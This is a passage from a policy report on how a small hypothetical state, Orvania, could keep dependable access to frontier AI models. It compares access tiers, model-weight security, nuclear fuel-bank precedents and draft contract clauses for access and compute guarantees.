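| API | Build services on a frontier model | Everything, at once | The state's requests; answers that others could use for distillation | Who the users are, and which model is answering |
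| API with fine-tuning | Adjust tone, format and some language skills | Everything, including the tuned version | The training examples as well | That tuning has not removed the safeguards |
| Copy run by the developer in the country | Keep requests at home and keep working if a foreign cable fails | Use, updates and new models | The weights, through a break-in or a bribed employee | The site, its staff and everyone with access |
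| Sealed weights on hardware the state owns | Run a closed model with no outside connection | Updates, and use too if the software needs a permit that expires | The weights, if someone defeats the hardware | The hardware at delivery, and the software after each update |
| Weights held by a licensed national operator | Study and adapt the model, and set its own filters | New versions; existing use only through courts or inspectors | A complete, usable copy | The operator's security, every copy and all further training |
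| Open weights with chips for inference | Keep a model permanently | Nothing, once the state has the weights | Only local data | That nobody uses the chips for a large training run |
| Chips for adaptation below a set limit | Teach an open model the national language or change its refusals | Nothing, though the chip supplier can refuse replacements | The adapted weights and local training text | The total operations in each project |
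| Unrestricted chips | Train national models up to the cap | The same | The new models and the methods behind them | Compliance with the cap |

The risk of theft rises sharply when closed weights enter the country, because anyone who copies them once can keep them for good. It falls with open weights, which are already public. The risk of a forbidden training run grows with the number of chips. Quality follows a different order, since under a high cap the first row would probably give Orvania better answers than the last.

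Limits on chips are harder to check than they sound because a chip that runs models can also train them. The other parties could ask Orvania to install its inference chips in groups of eight, with only slow connections between the groups. Each group could run a medium-sized model, but training a large one across all of them would be much harder. A limit on adaptation is easier to enforce in the cloud. Dennis and colleagues distinguish providers that rent out the hardware itself from those that offer ready-made tools on top of it. An operator that gave Orvania only ready-made adaptation tools could count the operations in each job and refuse any job that exceeded the limit. It would also have to total the operations across successive jobs, or Orvania could exceed the limit by splitting a large job into smaller ones.

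### Structured access and Belfield's two options

The idea of giving people partial access to a model is older than the proposals for a compute cap. *Structured access* (2022) uses its title term for an arrangement in which the developer keeps the software and gives users a controlled way to interact with it. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own version.

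A developer with an ordinary API keeps both sets of controls. If it offers fine-tuning, it loosens its control over modification a little. With sealed weights, it relies on hardware to enforce the controls, and with a national operator, it relies on inspectors and the law. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists structured access as a safety measure because all requests pass through one point, where the provider can filter them and cut off anyone who misuses the model. That single point is also the main weakness for a state worried about withdrawal, because the provider could cut off the state there too.

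*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of options between full secrecy and full release, and warns against judging them by what the developer intends. Google Research withheld the code for a technique that copied artistic styles, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. A week later someone leaked them, and anyone could download them. A licence that forbids copying would therefore do little to protect the weights unless the operator's security was much better than that of the people Meta approved.

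Belfield proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies and offers two options for sharing its models. With direct API access, users in every participating state send their requests to the project. With a transfer, the project sends the weights to a licensed entity in each state, such as a company or a public agency. That entity fine-tunes the model for local uses and runs an API for its own country.

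Direct access makes the weights easier to protect. A transfer lets each country run the model closer to its users, which can make it faster and more efficient. Belfield also suggests that after training a model, the project could sell its chips to the licensed entities and buy the next generation.

He compares the transfer to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under IAEA supervision. His International AI Agency would watch for copying and for fine-tuning that adds dangerous capabilities. The agency would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can detect stolen uranium by weighing what is left. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so the agency would have to watch every route by which data could leave the building.

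Both options are for participating states, by which Belfield means American allies. He leaves open what countries in the Global South could bargain for, so Orvania might have to negotiate to participate before it could choose between the two options.

### What companies offer and what they have delivered

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, aiming to start ten national or regional projects (OpenAI, 2025). It offers to help build data centres in partner countries, provide a customised ChatGPT and raise a start-up fund. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, including its sites in the United States.

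This arrangement is closest to a copy of the model that the developer runs inside the country. In its security terms, OpenAI keeps control over everyone with access to its models and says no person or organisation will get access without its direct approval. It also assesses each new model before deployment and warns that some may be too risky to deploy in certain locations. A state could therefore host the data centre and still not get the newest model.

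Hosting wouldn't give the state control over the rules either. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows local versions of ChatGPT to change language and tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If local law requires something to be left out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia when it published these terms in February.

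The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced Emirati investment in American sites and a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At the power use of the H100 cluster described earlier, 200 megawatts could power about 160,000 H100s, excluding cooling, which is enough to train another Grok 4 in 90 days. But the announcement doesn't reserve any of this capacity for the Emirati government or give terms for ending the arrangement, so it isn't evidence of a compute guarantee.

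The site was still under construction in August 2026. An executive of Khazna Data Centers, the builder, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that the company expected to hand over capacity in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna has an interest in reassuring its customers. On 27 October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described the progress of the first phase as unclear and all later phases as only planned.

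The same article reports that Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March, and that an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. By September the UAE was reworking the larger campus into a network of smaller sites with underground facilities and air defences. A state that keeps a copy of a model at home can still use it if a cable breaks, but in a war that copy may be less safe than one abroad.

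Google has gone further towards letting customers run a closed model themselves. It announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would run on Nvidia systems that customers could buy and keep on their own premises (Shirodkar, 2025). That August, SiliconANGLE reported that the air-gapped version, which has no link to the internet or to Google's cloud, was generally available, while the connected version was still in preview (*Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Google Cloud describes the hardware and software as operating "entirely within your sovereign perimeter" (*Google Distributed Cloud*).

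This is a working product and the nearest commercial example of sealed weights on a customer's own hardware. Google can't remotely switch off a disconnected machine, but Orvania should ask whether the software needs a licence that expires, who carries in the updates, and whether Google's engineers have to make repairs. The contract should also name the models. Shirodkar promised Google's "most capable models", but the update Google Cloud announced for connected customers in April 2026 was for the smaller Flash models.

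Three Singaporean government bodies were among the early adopters of on-premises Gemini, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Singapore also has its open-weight SEA-LION models, so its government can use a closed model on its own premises as well as open ones that no supplier can take back. OpenAI announced in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that it was making its open-weight models part of its country programme.

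### What it takes to hold closed weights

Foreign intelligence services may be among those most interested in stealing a frontier model. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. According to Belfield, a site needs at least SL3 to reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, and SL4 or SL5 to resist a determined state. In September 2024, he wrote that no AI company had reached even SL3.

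SL4 or SL5 would change who could work at the site, and how. Belfield gives examples from secret government facilities, where staff may need to be citizens without close family in a hostile country. Officials may examine their finances and private lives and require approval for foreign travel. Staff work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and may have to do without tools such as Slack and Zoom. He expects such rules to make hiring harder and slow research down. Orvania already has few experienced engineers, and some of the best may have foreign passports or relatives in a hostile country.

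A slow internet connection is a much cheaper protection:

> time to copy the weights = size in bits ÷ bits per second

A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection and 93 days over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. English text takes about four bytes per token, so the slower connection could still carry 31,000 tokens of answers a second. A slow connection would not stop an employee with a portable drive, so the site would also need searches, locked server cages and a rule that nobody enters alone.

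The required security level should depend on how much a thief would gain. As long as open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, someone who stole a year-old closed model would get little that they couldn't download, and SL3 might be enough to protect it. If the agreement stopped licensed developers from publishing weights, older models would remain worth stealing for longer.

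### Choosing for a crisis

Suppose Orvania needs a model that writes good Orvanian and keeps working if a war or a political dispute cuts the country off. Its data centres can keep out ordinary criminals, but not a capable foreign intelligence service.

An API with fine-tuning might meet the language need, but it could stop on the first day of the crisis. A copy run by the developer in Orvania would keep working if a cable broke, but not if the developer's home government ordered it shut down. The developer might also refuse to put its newest model in a poorly protected building.

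Sealed weights would do better in a political dispute, as long as no permit expired. But a foreign agent who bribed a technician could get hours alone with the machine, and researchers have already extracted keys from protected processors with cheap equipment. A licensed national operator would be even easier to steal from, because its engineers could copy the weights directly.

The remaining option is open weights with chips for inference. The intelligence service would have no need to steal these weights, since it could download them. Orvania would first need to adapt the model, and it could rent the compute for that abroad as long as the training text contained no secrets. Repeating the continued pre-training of Singapore's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model would cost about $214,000, as calculated earlier.

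Running the result is cheap. Suppose public services need 100,000 answers a day during the crisis, at 2,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens in total. By the inference formula, at 20% utilisation, one H100 could produce:

> 10¹⁵ × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 27 billion) ≈ 3,700 tokens per second, or 320 million a day

One chip would be enough if requests arrived evenly, but they won't, and small servers rarely reach 20% utilisation. Orvania could buy 16 chips for about $500,000 and put eight at each of two sites. If half the day's requests arrived within two hours, the 16 chips could handle them even at 5% utilisation. The chips and the adaptation would together cost about $714,000, excluding salaries, buildings and failed experiments.

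In normal times, Orvania should use the licensed model through the API, because that model will usually give better answers than the fallback model. Orvania should also send a small share of real requests to the fallback model every day. Otherwise, staff may not find out until a crisis that the fallback model is using outdated tax rules.

If Orvania wanted a better fallback, it could next ask for sealed weights of a licensed model about a year old. A one-terabyte model takes at least 13 H100s to hold, so two eight-chip servers in a single guarded room could run it, and Orvania wouldn't need to improve security at every government data centre. The room would need vetted staff, a slow outside connection and alarms that shut the servers down if anyone opened them. Before the weights arrived, an outside team should try to steal a dummy file of the same size, including by posing as repair staff.

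That upgrade might reach SL3, but probably not the level needed for the newest model. Belfield expects that even leading companies will need help from their governments' intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. Orvania might have to ask an ally's agency for help, and that agency would then know a lot about how to get into the room.

### Earning a higher tier

A state might invest more in security if it knew what it would get in return. OpenAI's published terms for countries include no test a government can pass to earn the right to a particular model. The American chip rule of January 2025 also gave countries no way to qualify for its top group.

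The F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield uses as a model for his joint project, has three tiers of partners. A partner's tier reflects how much it pays, how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. This may be a fair way to share the cost of a fighter, but it would be a poor way to decide who can hold model weights safely, because a rich state with weak security could rank above a poorer state with excellent security.

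Published security conditions would be fairer, and Orvania would know what to build. But a government could satisfy the list without being secure. Even if a test team fails to break in, a better-funded intelligence service might succeed. If the judges are wrong and the weights are stolen, nobody can recover them. The conditions should therefore include surprise tests as well as a checklist, and the first model a state receives should be an old one. After a year without a serious failure, it could receive a newer one.

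Orvania can't credibly certify that it has met the conditions. The developer is an obvious candidate to judge, because it knows its own model best and would suffer from a theft, but it might prefer to keep selling API access. The developer's home government may know which spies are interested in Orvania, but it could reject the site over an unrelated quarrel.

An international agency like the one Belfield proposes would be the best judge of whether a site meets the conditions, but it doesn't exist yet. Its inspectors would also learn the weaknesses of every site, and governments might refuse to share intelligence about threats. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agency decide, but allow the developer or its government to delay a delivery briefly if it shows the agency evidence of a specific threat.

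The agency would also need to be able to move a state to a lower tier. It could hold back updates to sealed weights, or let a permit expire after a failed inspection. It would have much more trouble getting weights back from a national operator, so it should set the strictest conditions for that tier. It could not take back open weights at all, so Orvania would keep its fallback even if it failed an inspection.

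## Writing a guarantee that holds in a dispute

Whichever arrangement Orvania chooses, its supplier may one day cut it off and claim a good reason. Governments have already tried to write a guarantee that would survive such a dispute over reactor fuel. Since the early 2000s, they have offered to supply countries with fuel in the hope that those countries would not learn to make it themselves.

### Guaranteed fuel instead of national enrichment

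Most reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which contains up to 5% uranium-235, the easily split form. A plant that enriches uranium to this level can also make bomb material, so governments worried about proliferation want few countries to own one. A country without a plant has to trust a foreign seller, much as Orvania would have to trust a licensed developer.

Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" (quoted in Arms Control Today, *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*). *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how this promise got into the treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries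 without the weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and the two powers began revising the text in 1967. They needed the objectors' signatures because several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade. But Article IV sets no quantity, price or delivery date, so a country whose fuel stops arriving can't point to a specific amount it is owed.

The IAEA's fuel bank comes closer to a guarantee. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, pledged $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments gave another $100 million and the IAEA's board approved the bank. The board approved it in December 2010, and the first fuel reached the site in Kazakhstan in October 2019. The IAEA (2019) expects the $150 million to fund the bank for 20 years. The bank holds 90 tonnes of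 fuel, roughly a full load for one typical reactor.

A country can draw on the IAEA's fuel bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power plant and it can't get fuel any other way. The country must also have an inspection agreement that covers the fuel, the IAEA's latest report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the IAEA's board must have no open question about the country's compliance. The country pays the full cost of restocking and may use the fuel only to generate power.

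The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* relays a statement from the plant that stores the fuel, which said no country had requested any fuel since the bank opened. The IAEA always expected requests to be rare, so the lack of requests doesn't make the bank a failure, but nobody knows how it would perform in a real dispute.

### Why many states kept the right to enrich

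*Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* (Horner and Meier) describes a 2004 speech in which President George W. Bush offered assured fuel to countries that would "renounce" enrichment. American officials later dropped the demand, but the International Peace Institute (2010) noted that some states still saw the fuel proposals as an attempt to erode their Article IV rights.

In June 2009, the G-77 (2009), a group of developing countries speaking jointly with China, told the IAEA's board that it could not endorse any of the plans. Apart from the question of rights, it had practical objections that would also apply to an AI guarantee:

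- A supplier could claim that it had stopped for technical or commercial reasons, and so prevent the bank from responding to what was really a political decision.
- Enriched uranium is not finished fuel. A reactor needs fuel assemblies, and its manufacturer usually owns the technology for making them.
- A country could lose its eligibility because of a report that rested on allegations.

On the last point, NTI argues that a majority of the board's 35 countries could vote to reject a spurious accusation. That is more reassuring to a country with many allies on the board than to one with few.

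The 2010 plan explicitly preserved the right of countries using the bank to enrich uranium. No country voted against it, whereas eight had opposed a Russian fuel reserve a year earlier. Of those eight, four now abstained, one was absent and three had left the board. The new wording and the change in board membership probably both helped.

The United Arab Emirates made the opposite choice. In an agreement with the United States that took effect in December 2009, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* reports that it would instead buy fuel from reliable foreign suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331* records that Article 7 makes the ban binding, and that the United States may end the agreement and demand its nuclear material back. An analysis by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, adds that the ban continues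 after the agreement ends for as long as supplied material remains in the country.

The UAE could therefore lose its American supplies and still be bound by the restraint it had promised in return. It could accept this partly because several countries sell reactor fuel. If Orvania gave up frontier training under a cap with two or three licensed developers, it would have far fewer sellers to turn to.

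### When sharing prevents a race

In a paper they call preliminary, Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to study when a trade of technology for restraint can last without a court to enforce it. In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, compete for an AI breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce an ordinary discovery with immediate benefits, and any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough. It can also cause an accident that harms both states.

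Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, cooperation ends for good.

Whether both sides accept the bargain depends largely on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At two discoveries behind, both sides prefer the bargain. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. They call this the Goldilocks effect, which occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would never drop out on its own. If discoveries are worth less, a laggard far enough behind will give up or take a deal, and if they are worth too much, the two sides race whatever the gap.

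Sharing technology can also help the laggard to race. In a version of the model where the leader can't see the laggard's research, the laggard may work in secret while still receiving technology that keeps it from falling further behind. Something similar may have happened with nuclear power. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

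The bargain can work even if monitoring is imperfect. Secret research costs money and can cause an accident that exposes it, so a laggard that expects the breakthrough to take a long time may prefer free technology. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. This arrangement can also hold, but it may collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to share and the laggard thinks it is cheating. Both results depend on the numbers chosen, and each version limits only one side's view of the other.

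The finding that matters most to Orvania is that if the leader pays the laggard without sharing knowledge, the gap grows until the leader has little reason to keep paying. A laggard that sees this coming may refuse the deal at the start. In a footnote, Stafford and Trager treat API access as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing knowledge. So a state that accepts only API access while its own engineers fall behind may have less leverage over its supplier each year. A cap might slow this by holding the leader back. Regular deliveries of weights or chips would help more, because Orvania would keep what it had received.

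Orvania alone is too far behind to threaten anyone with a race, so the leading countries would have little reason to offer it much unless they feared accidents in its laboratories. Orvania would do better to negotiate alongside countries that could plausibly train a frontier model, and to insist that every signatory get the same terms. Article IV came about in roughly this way.

### Why a model is not like fuel

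A country can buy reactor fuel years ahead. The IAEA's first delivery to its fuel bank took more than four weeks, but a reactor could keep running that long on the fuel already in its core. A country can't stockpile a model's answers in the same way, because citizens haven't asked the questions yet. If a hosted model stops, the service that depends on it stops immediately, so the fallback has to be running already or nearly so.

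Chips can be stored, but they lose value in storage. At the price used earlier, the fuel bank's $150 million would buy about 4,800 H100s. If the money had to last 20 years and the chips needed replacing every five, it would cover only about 1,200 at a time, even before paying for electricity.

Unlike fuel, weights aren't used up when a copy is released, so one deposit could protect a hundred states and would never need restocking. But suppliers will be much warier of releasing weights than of filling a fuel bank, because nobody can recall released weights the way the United States could recall its uranium from the UAE. Weights are also like unfinished fuel, because Orvania couldn't use them without chips, software to run the weights and keys to decrypt them.

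### Terms for an access guarantee

Most AI suppliers' standard terms put the risk of a government order on the customer, according to the Solicitors Journal (2026). They often treat such an order as force majeure, an event beyond the supplier's control, which excuses the supplier from providing the service but usually doesn't excuse the customer from paying. The journal suggests that large customers ask for proper notice, prompt restoration, lower fees if they have to use a weaker model, and the right to leave without penalty. It also suggests making the supplier responsible for export permits.

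Orvania can ask for more than a company can, because it can require the developer's home government to sign too. In this draft, "the supplier" means both the developer and that government. The quantities assume 100,000 requests a day.

1. Quantity: The supplier shall answer up to 36.5 million requests a year, each involving up to five pages of Orvanian text, and at least ten requests a second at busy times.
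2. Price: Orvania shall pay no more than any other government pays for the same model, and nothing for a model while the supplier suspends it. An independent auditor may inspect the other contracts.
3. New models: The supplier shall offer each model within 30 days of its public release, and restricted models on the conditions it sets for users at home. Once a year, it shall offer a model that beats the previous one on Orvania's tests, or let an inspector confirm that it has none.
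4. Suspension: The supplier may suspend a model for a serious safety defect if it also does so at home. It may suspend an individual user for a proven forbidden use, and the whole service if bills remain unpaid for 90 days. A government order doesn't otherwise excuse it.
5. Notice: The supplier shall give 60 days' notice with written reasons. In an emergency it may act at once, but it shall give reasons within 24 hours and restore the service after seven days unless the arbitrators extend the suspension.
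6. Ruling: Each side shall choose one arbitrator, and the third shall come from a list agreed at signing. They shall rule within seven days, even if one side stays away. The side that suspended the service has to prove its case.
7. Fallback: If the service fails for 72 hours for any reason, and the supplier offers no substitute that passes Orvania's tests, an agreed fallback shall begin.
8. Restraint: If the arbitrators find a suspension wrongful, Orvania may train models up to the licensed developers' limit until the service returns.

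The yearly duty to offer a better model uses the fixed schedule from Stafford and Trager, and the inspector deals with the problem of bad luck. The words "for any reason" in the fallback clause address the G-77's worry about disguised cut-offs, because Orvania wouldn't have to prove a motive. An accusation alone also couldn't end the service for long.

Home governments will probably object most to the arbitrators. A government that suspends a model on security grounds won't want to show its evidence to foreigners. One arbitrator with a security clearance could read the evidence privately, and the panel could assume that any evidence the government withheld would not have justified the suspension. If the other side rejects that, Orvania should focus on the fallback.

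The restraint clause avoids the UAE's position, in which the promise can remain in force after the supply stops. It would not release Orvania from the cap. Under a high cap, Orvania has too few chips to gain much from the freedom the clause gives it, but a group of states might have enough. They could agree that all members may use the clause when any one is wrongly cut off. That would give the supplier a stronger reason not to cut off any member, though a dispute over one small country could then weaken the whole agreement.

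The fuel bank took 13 years to go from pledge to delivery, so Orvania's obligations should begin only after the fallback has passed its first test.

### Comparing fallbacks

| Fallback | How soon it could work | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | The same day, if tested in advance | The same government, if it controls both suppliers |
| Weights in escrow | Days, if chips and software are ready | The host country, or a home government that forbids release |
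| Reserve chips with an open model | The same day | Neglect, because the model and chips go out of date |
| Right to convert access into compute | Months or years | Export controls, or a lack of power and engineers |

In escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. For a model, the developer could deposit encrypted weights with an international agency and split the key among holders in five countries, any three of whom could unlock the weights together. The developer would also have to deposit the software needed to run the model. Every three months, the agency should run the deposited copy and compare its answers with the live model's, because the developer might otherwise leave an incomplete file or an old version. The home government should license the release at the time of deposit, because it is unlikely to grant a license during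 a dispute.

Location matters too. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed transit agreements with both Russia and China to move fuel to and from its bank there. Copies of a model can be stored in several countries at little extra cost, although each one adds to the risk of theft.

Suppliers have good reason to fear escrow, because Orvania might provoke a suspension to obtain the weights, and a month-long dispute could lead to their permanent release. A two-stage arrangement would reduce both problems. At first, the agency would run the model for Orvania on its own chips without handing over the weights. It would hand them over, inside sealed hardware, only if the supplier still refused to restore the service 90 days after losing the case. The other parties might agree to this only for a model about a year old.

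The value of a conversion right depends on the rate. At 2,000 tokens per request, Orvania's annual allowance comes to 73 billion tokens. At the rate calculated earlier, this would convert into the output of between two and three H100s, too little to train a national model. The agreement should therefore fix the number of chips in advance. Orvania gave up an offer of 1,000 chips when it chose access, so it could ask for the right to take up that offer later.

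Even then, the government that cut off the model could probably stop the shipment too. The chips would therefore have to be stored in a third country, and 1,000 idle H100s would tie up about $31 million. Several states could share a pool and rent it out until one of them needed it, under a clause letting the agency reclaim the chips within days. Conversion would still be slow if Orvania had no building or engineers, so it works better as compensation after a long dispute than as an emergency service.

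Orvania should first arrange a small local model and a second supplier under another government's jurisdiction. Escrow is worth negotiating for work that neither can do.

### Running the terms through June 2026

Suppose Orvania had this guarantee, with an escrow deposit, and its tax office had started using Fable 5 just before the American order of 12 June 2026 barred all foreigners from using it.

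| Date | What the terms would require | What a determined government could do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Orvania stops paying for Fable 5 and switches to a tested replacement | Cut off the replacement too, if it controls that supplier |
| 13 June | The supplier gives written reasons | Cite national security and say no more |
| 15 June | The escrow agency starts running its copy, if no substitute has passed Orvania's tests | Threaten the agency or its host with sanctions |
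| 19 June | The arbitrators rule, and the service returns unless they extend the suspension | Ignore the ruling |
| 26 June | Foreign and American partners get Mythos 5 back on the same conditions | Exempt only the Americans |

The price and fallback clauses would have helped most in practice. Anthropic's older models kept working, so the tax office could probably have used one of those. Escrow would have added little, because a model released three days earlier might not have reached the agency. Escrow would matter more if a government cut off every model from every developer it controlled.

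The order would probably have failed the suspension clause because it applied only to foreigners, even though Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone. The arbitrators might still have found a real danger and allowed a suspension that also covered Americans. If they had ruled for Orvania, the developer would still have faced criminal penalties for complying with the ruling, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed offline until the US government lifted the order.

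The guarantee would have helped least with Mythos 5. Orvania's network defenders had no equally good substitute, and a government that barred foreigners from using the model would hardly have let its developer deposit a copy abroad. The clause on restricted models would have given Orvania a legal complaint but no way to defend its networks while the complaint was pending.

A determined government can ignore any clause that requires it to act, but it has much more trouble stopping a model that already runs on Orvania's servers or blocking the payout of money it deposited in advance. Orvania could ask the supplier to deposit a year's fees with a bank in a third country, which would pay Orvania automatically after a ruling in its favor. The money wouldn't restore the service, and a large government might consider the sum small, but Orvania could use it to pay for a replacement.

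### Terms for a compute guarantee

A compute guarantee needs the same signatories and arbitrators, but different promises. The first is delivery:

> The supplier shall install chips equal to 1,000 H100s in Orvania by an agreed date, with the network, software and spare parts they need. Delivery is complete when the cluster has performed a test job of 10²³ operations within seven days.

At the Swiss rate of utilisation, the test would take about five and a half days, so a cluster with a badly faulty network would fail it. A pallet of chips would not count as a delivery, which avoids the problem of unfinished fuel. The home government should issue the export licences before Orvania signs. If the cluster is late, the supplier should provide the same number of chip-hours from a data centre in a third country until the cluster works.

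The second promise is replacement:

> Each year the supplier shall replace a fifth of the cluster with the newest chips it sells to anyone. The cluster's capacity shall always be at least one-thousandth of the largest licensed developer's.

A fixed number of H100-equivalents would let the supplier send fewer chips as each one became faster. Tying the amount to the largest developer's compute prevents this, but the other parties will worry that a growing cluster could be used to break the cap sooner. They could let the agency freeze the growth of every unlicensed cluster at once, as long as it couldn't single out Orvania.

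The third is inspection:

> With one day's notice, inspectors may count the chips and measure their power and network use. They may not read citizens' files or copy model weights. They may pause a suspicious training run for seven days, but only the arbitrators may stop public services.

A country that draws on the IAEA's fuel bank promises not to enrich the fuel further or pass it on without permission. Orvania could likewise promise to keep its training runs under the limit and not to resell its chips or rent them to foreign developers without approval. If the chips have a remote switch, it should need keys from both Orvania and the agency. The agency then couldn't use the switch without Orvania's agreement, so the other parties might insist that the arbitrators hold a third key and that any two keys be enough to operate it.

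If a government refuses the next delivery, winning the case won't get Orvania any new chips. The contract should therefore let Orvania place each yearly order early enough that its existing chips will still be useful while it pursues the dispute or looks for another seller.
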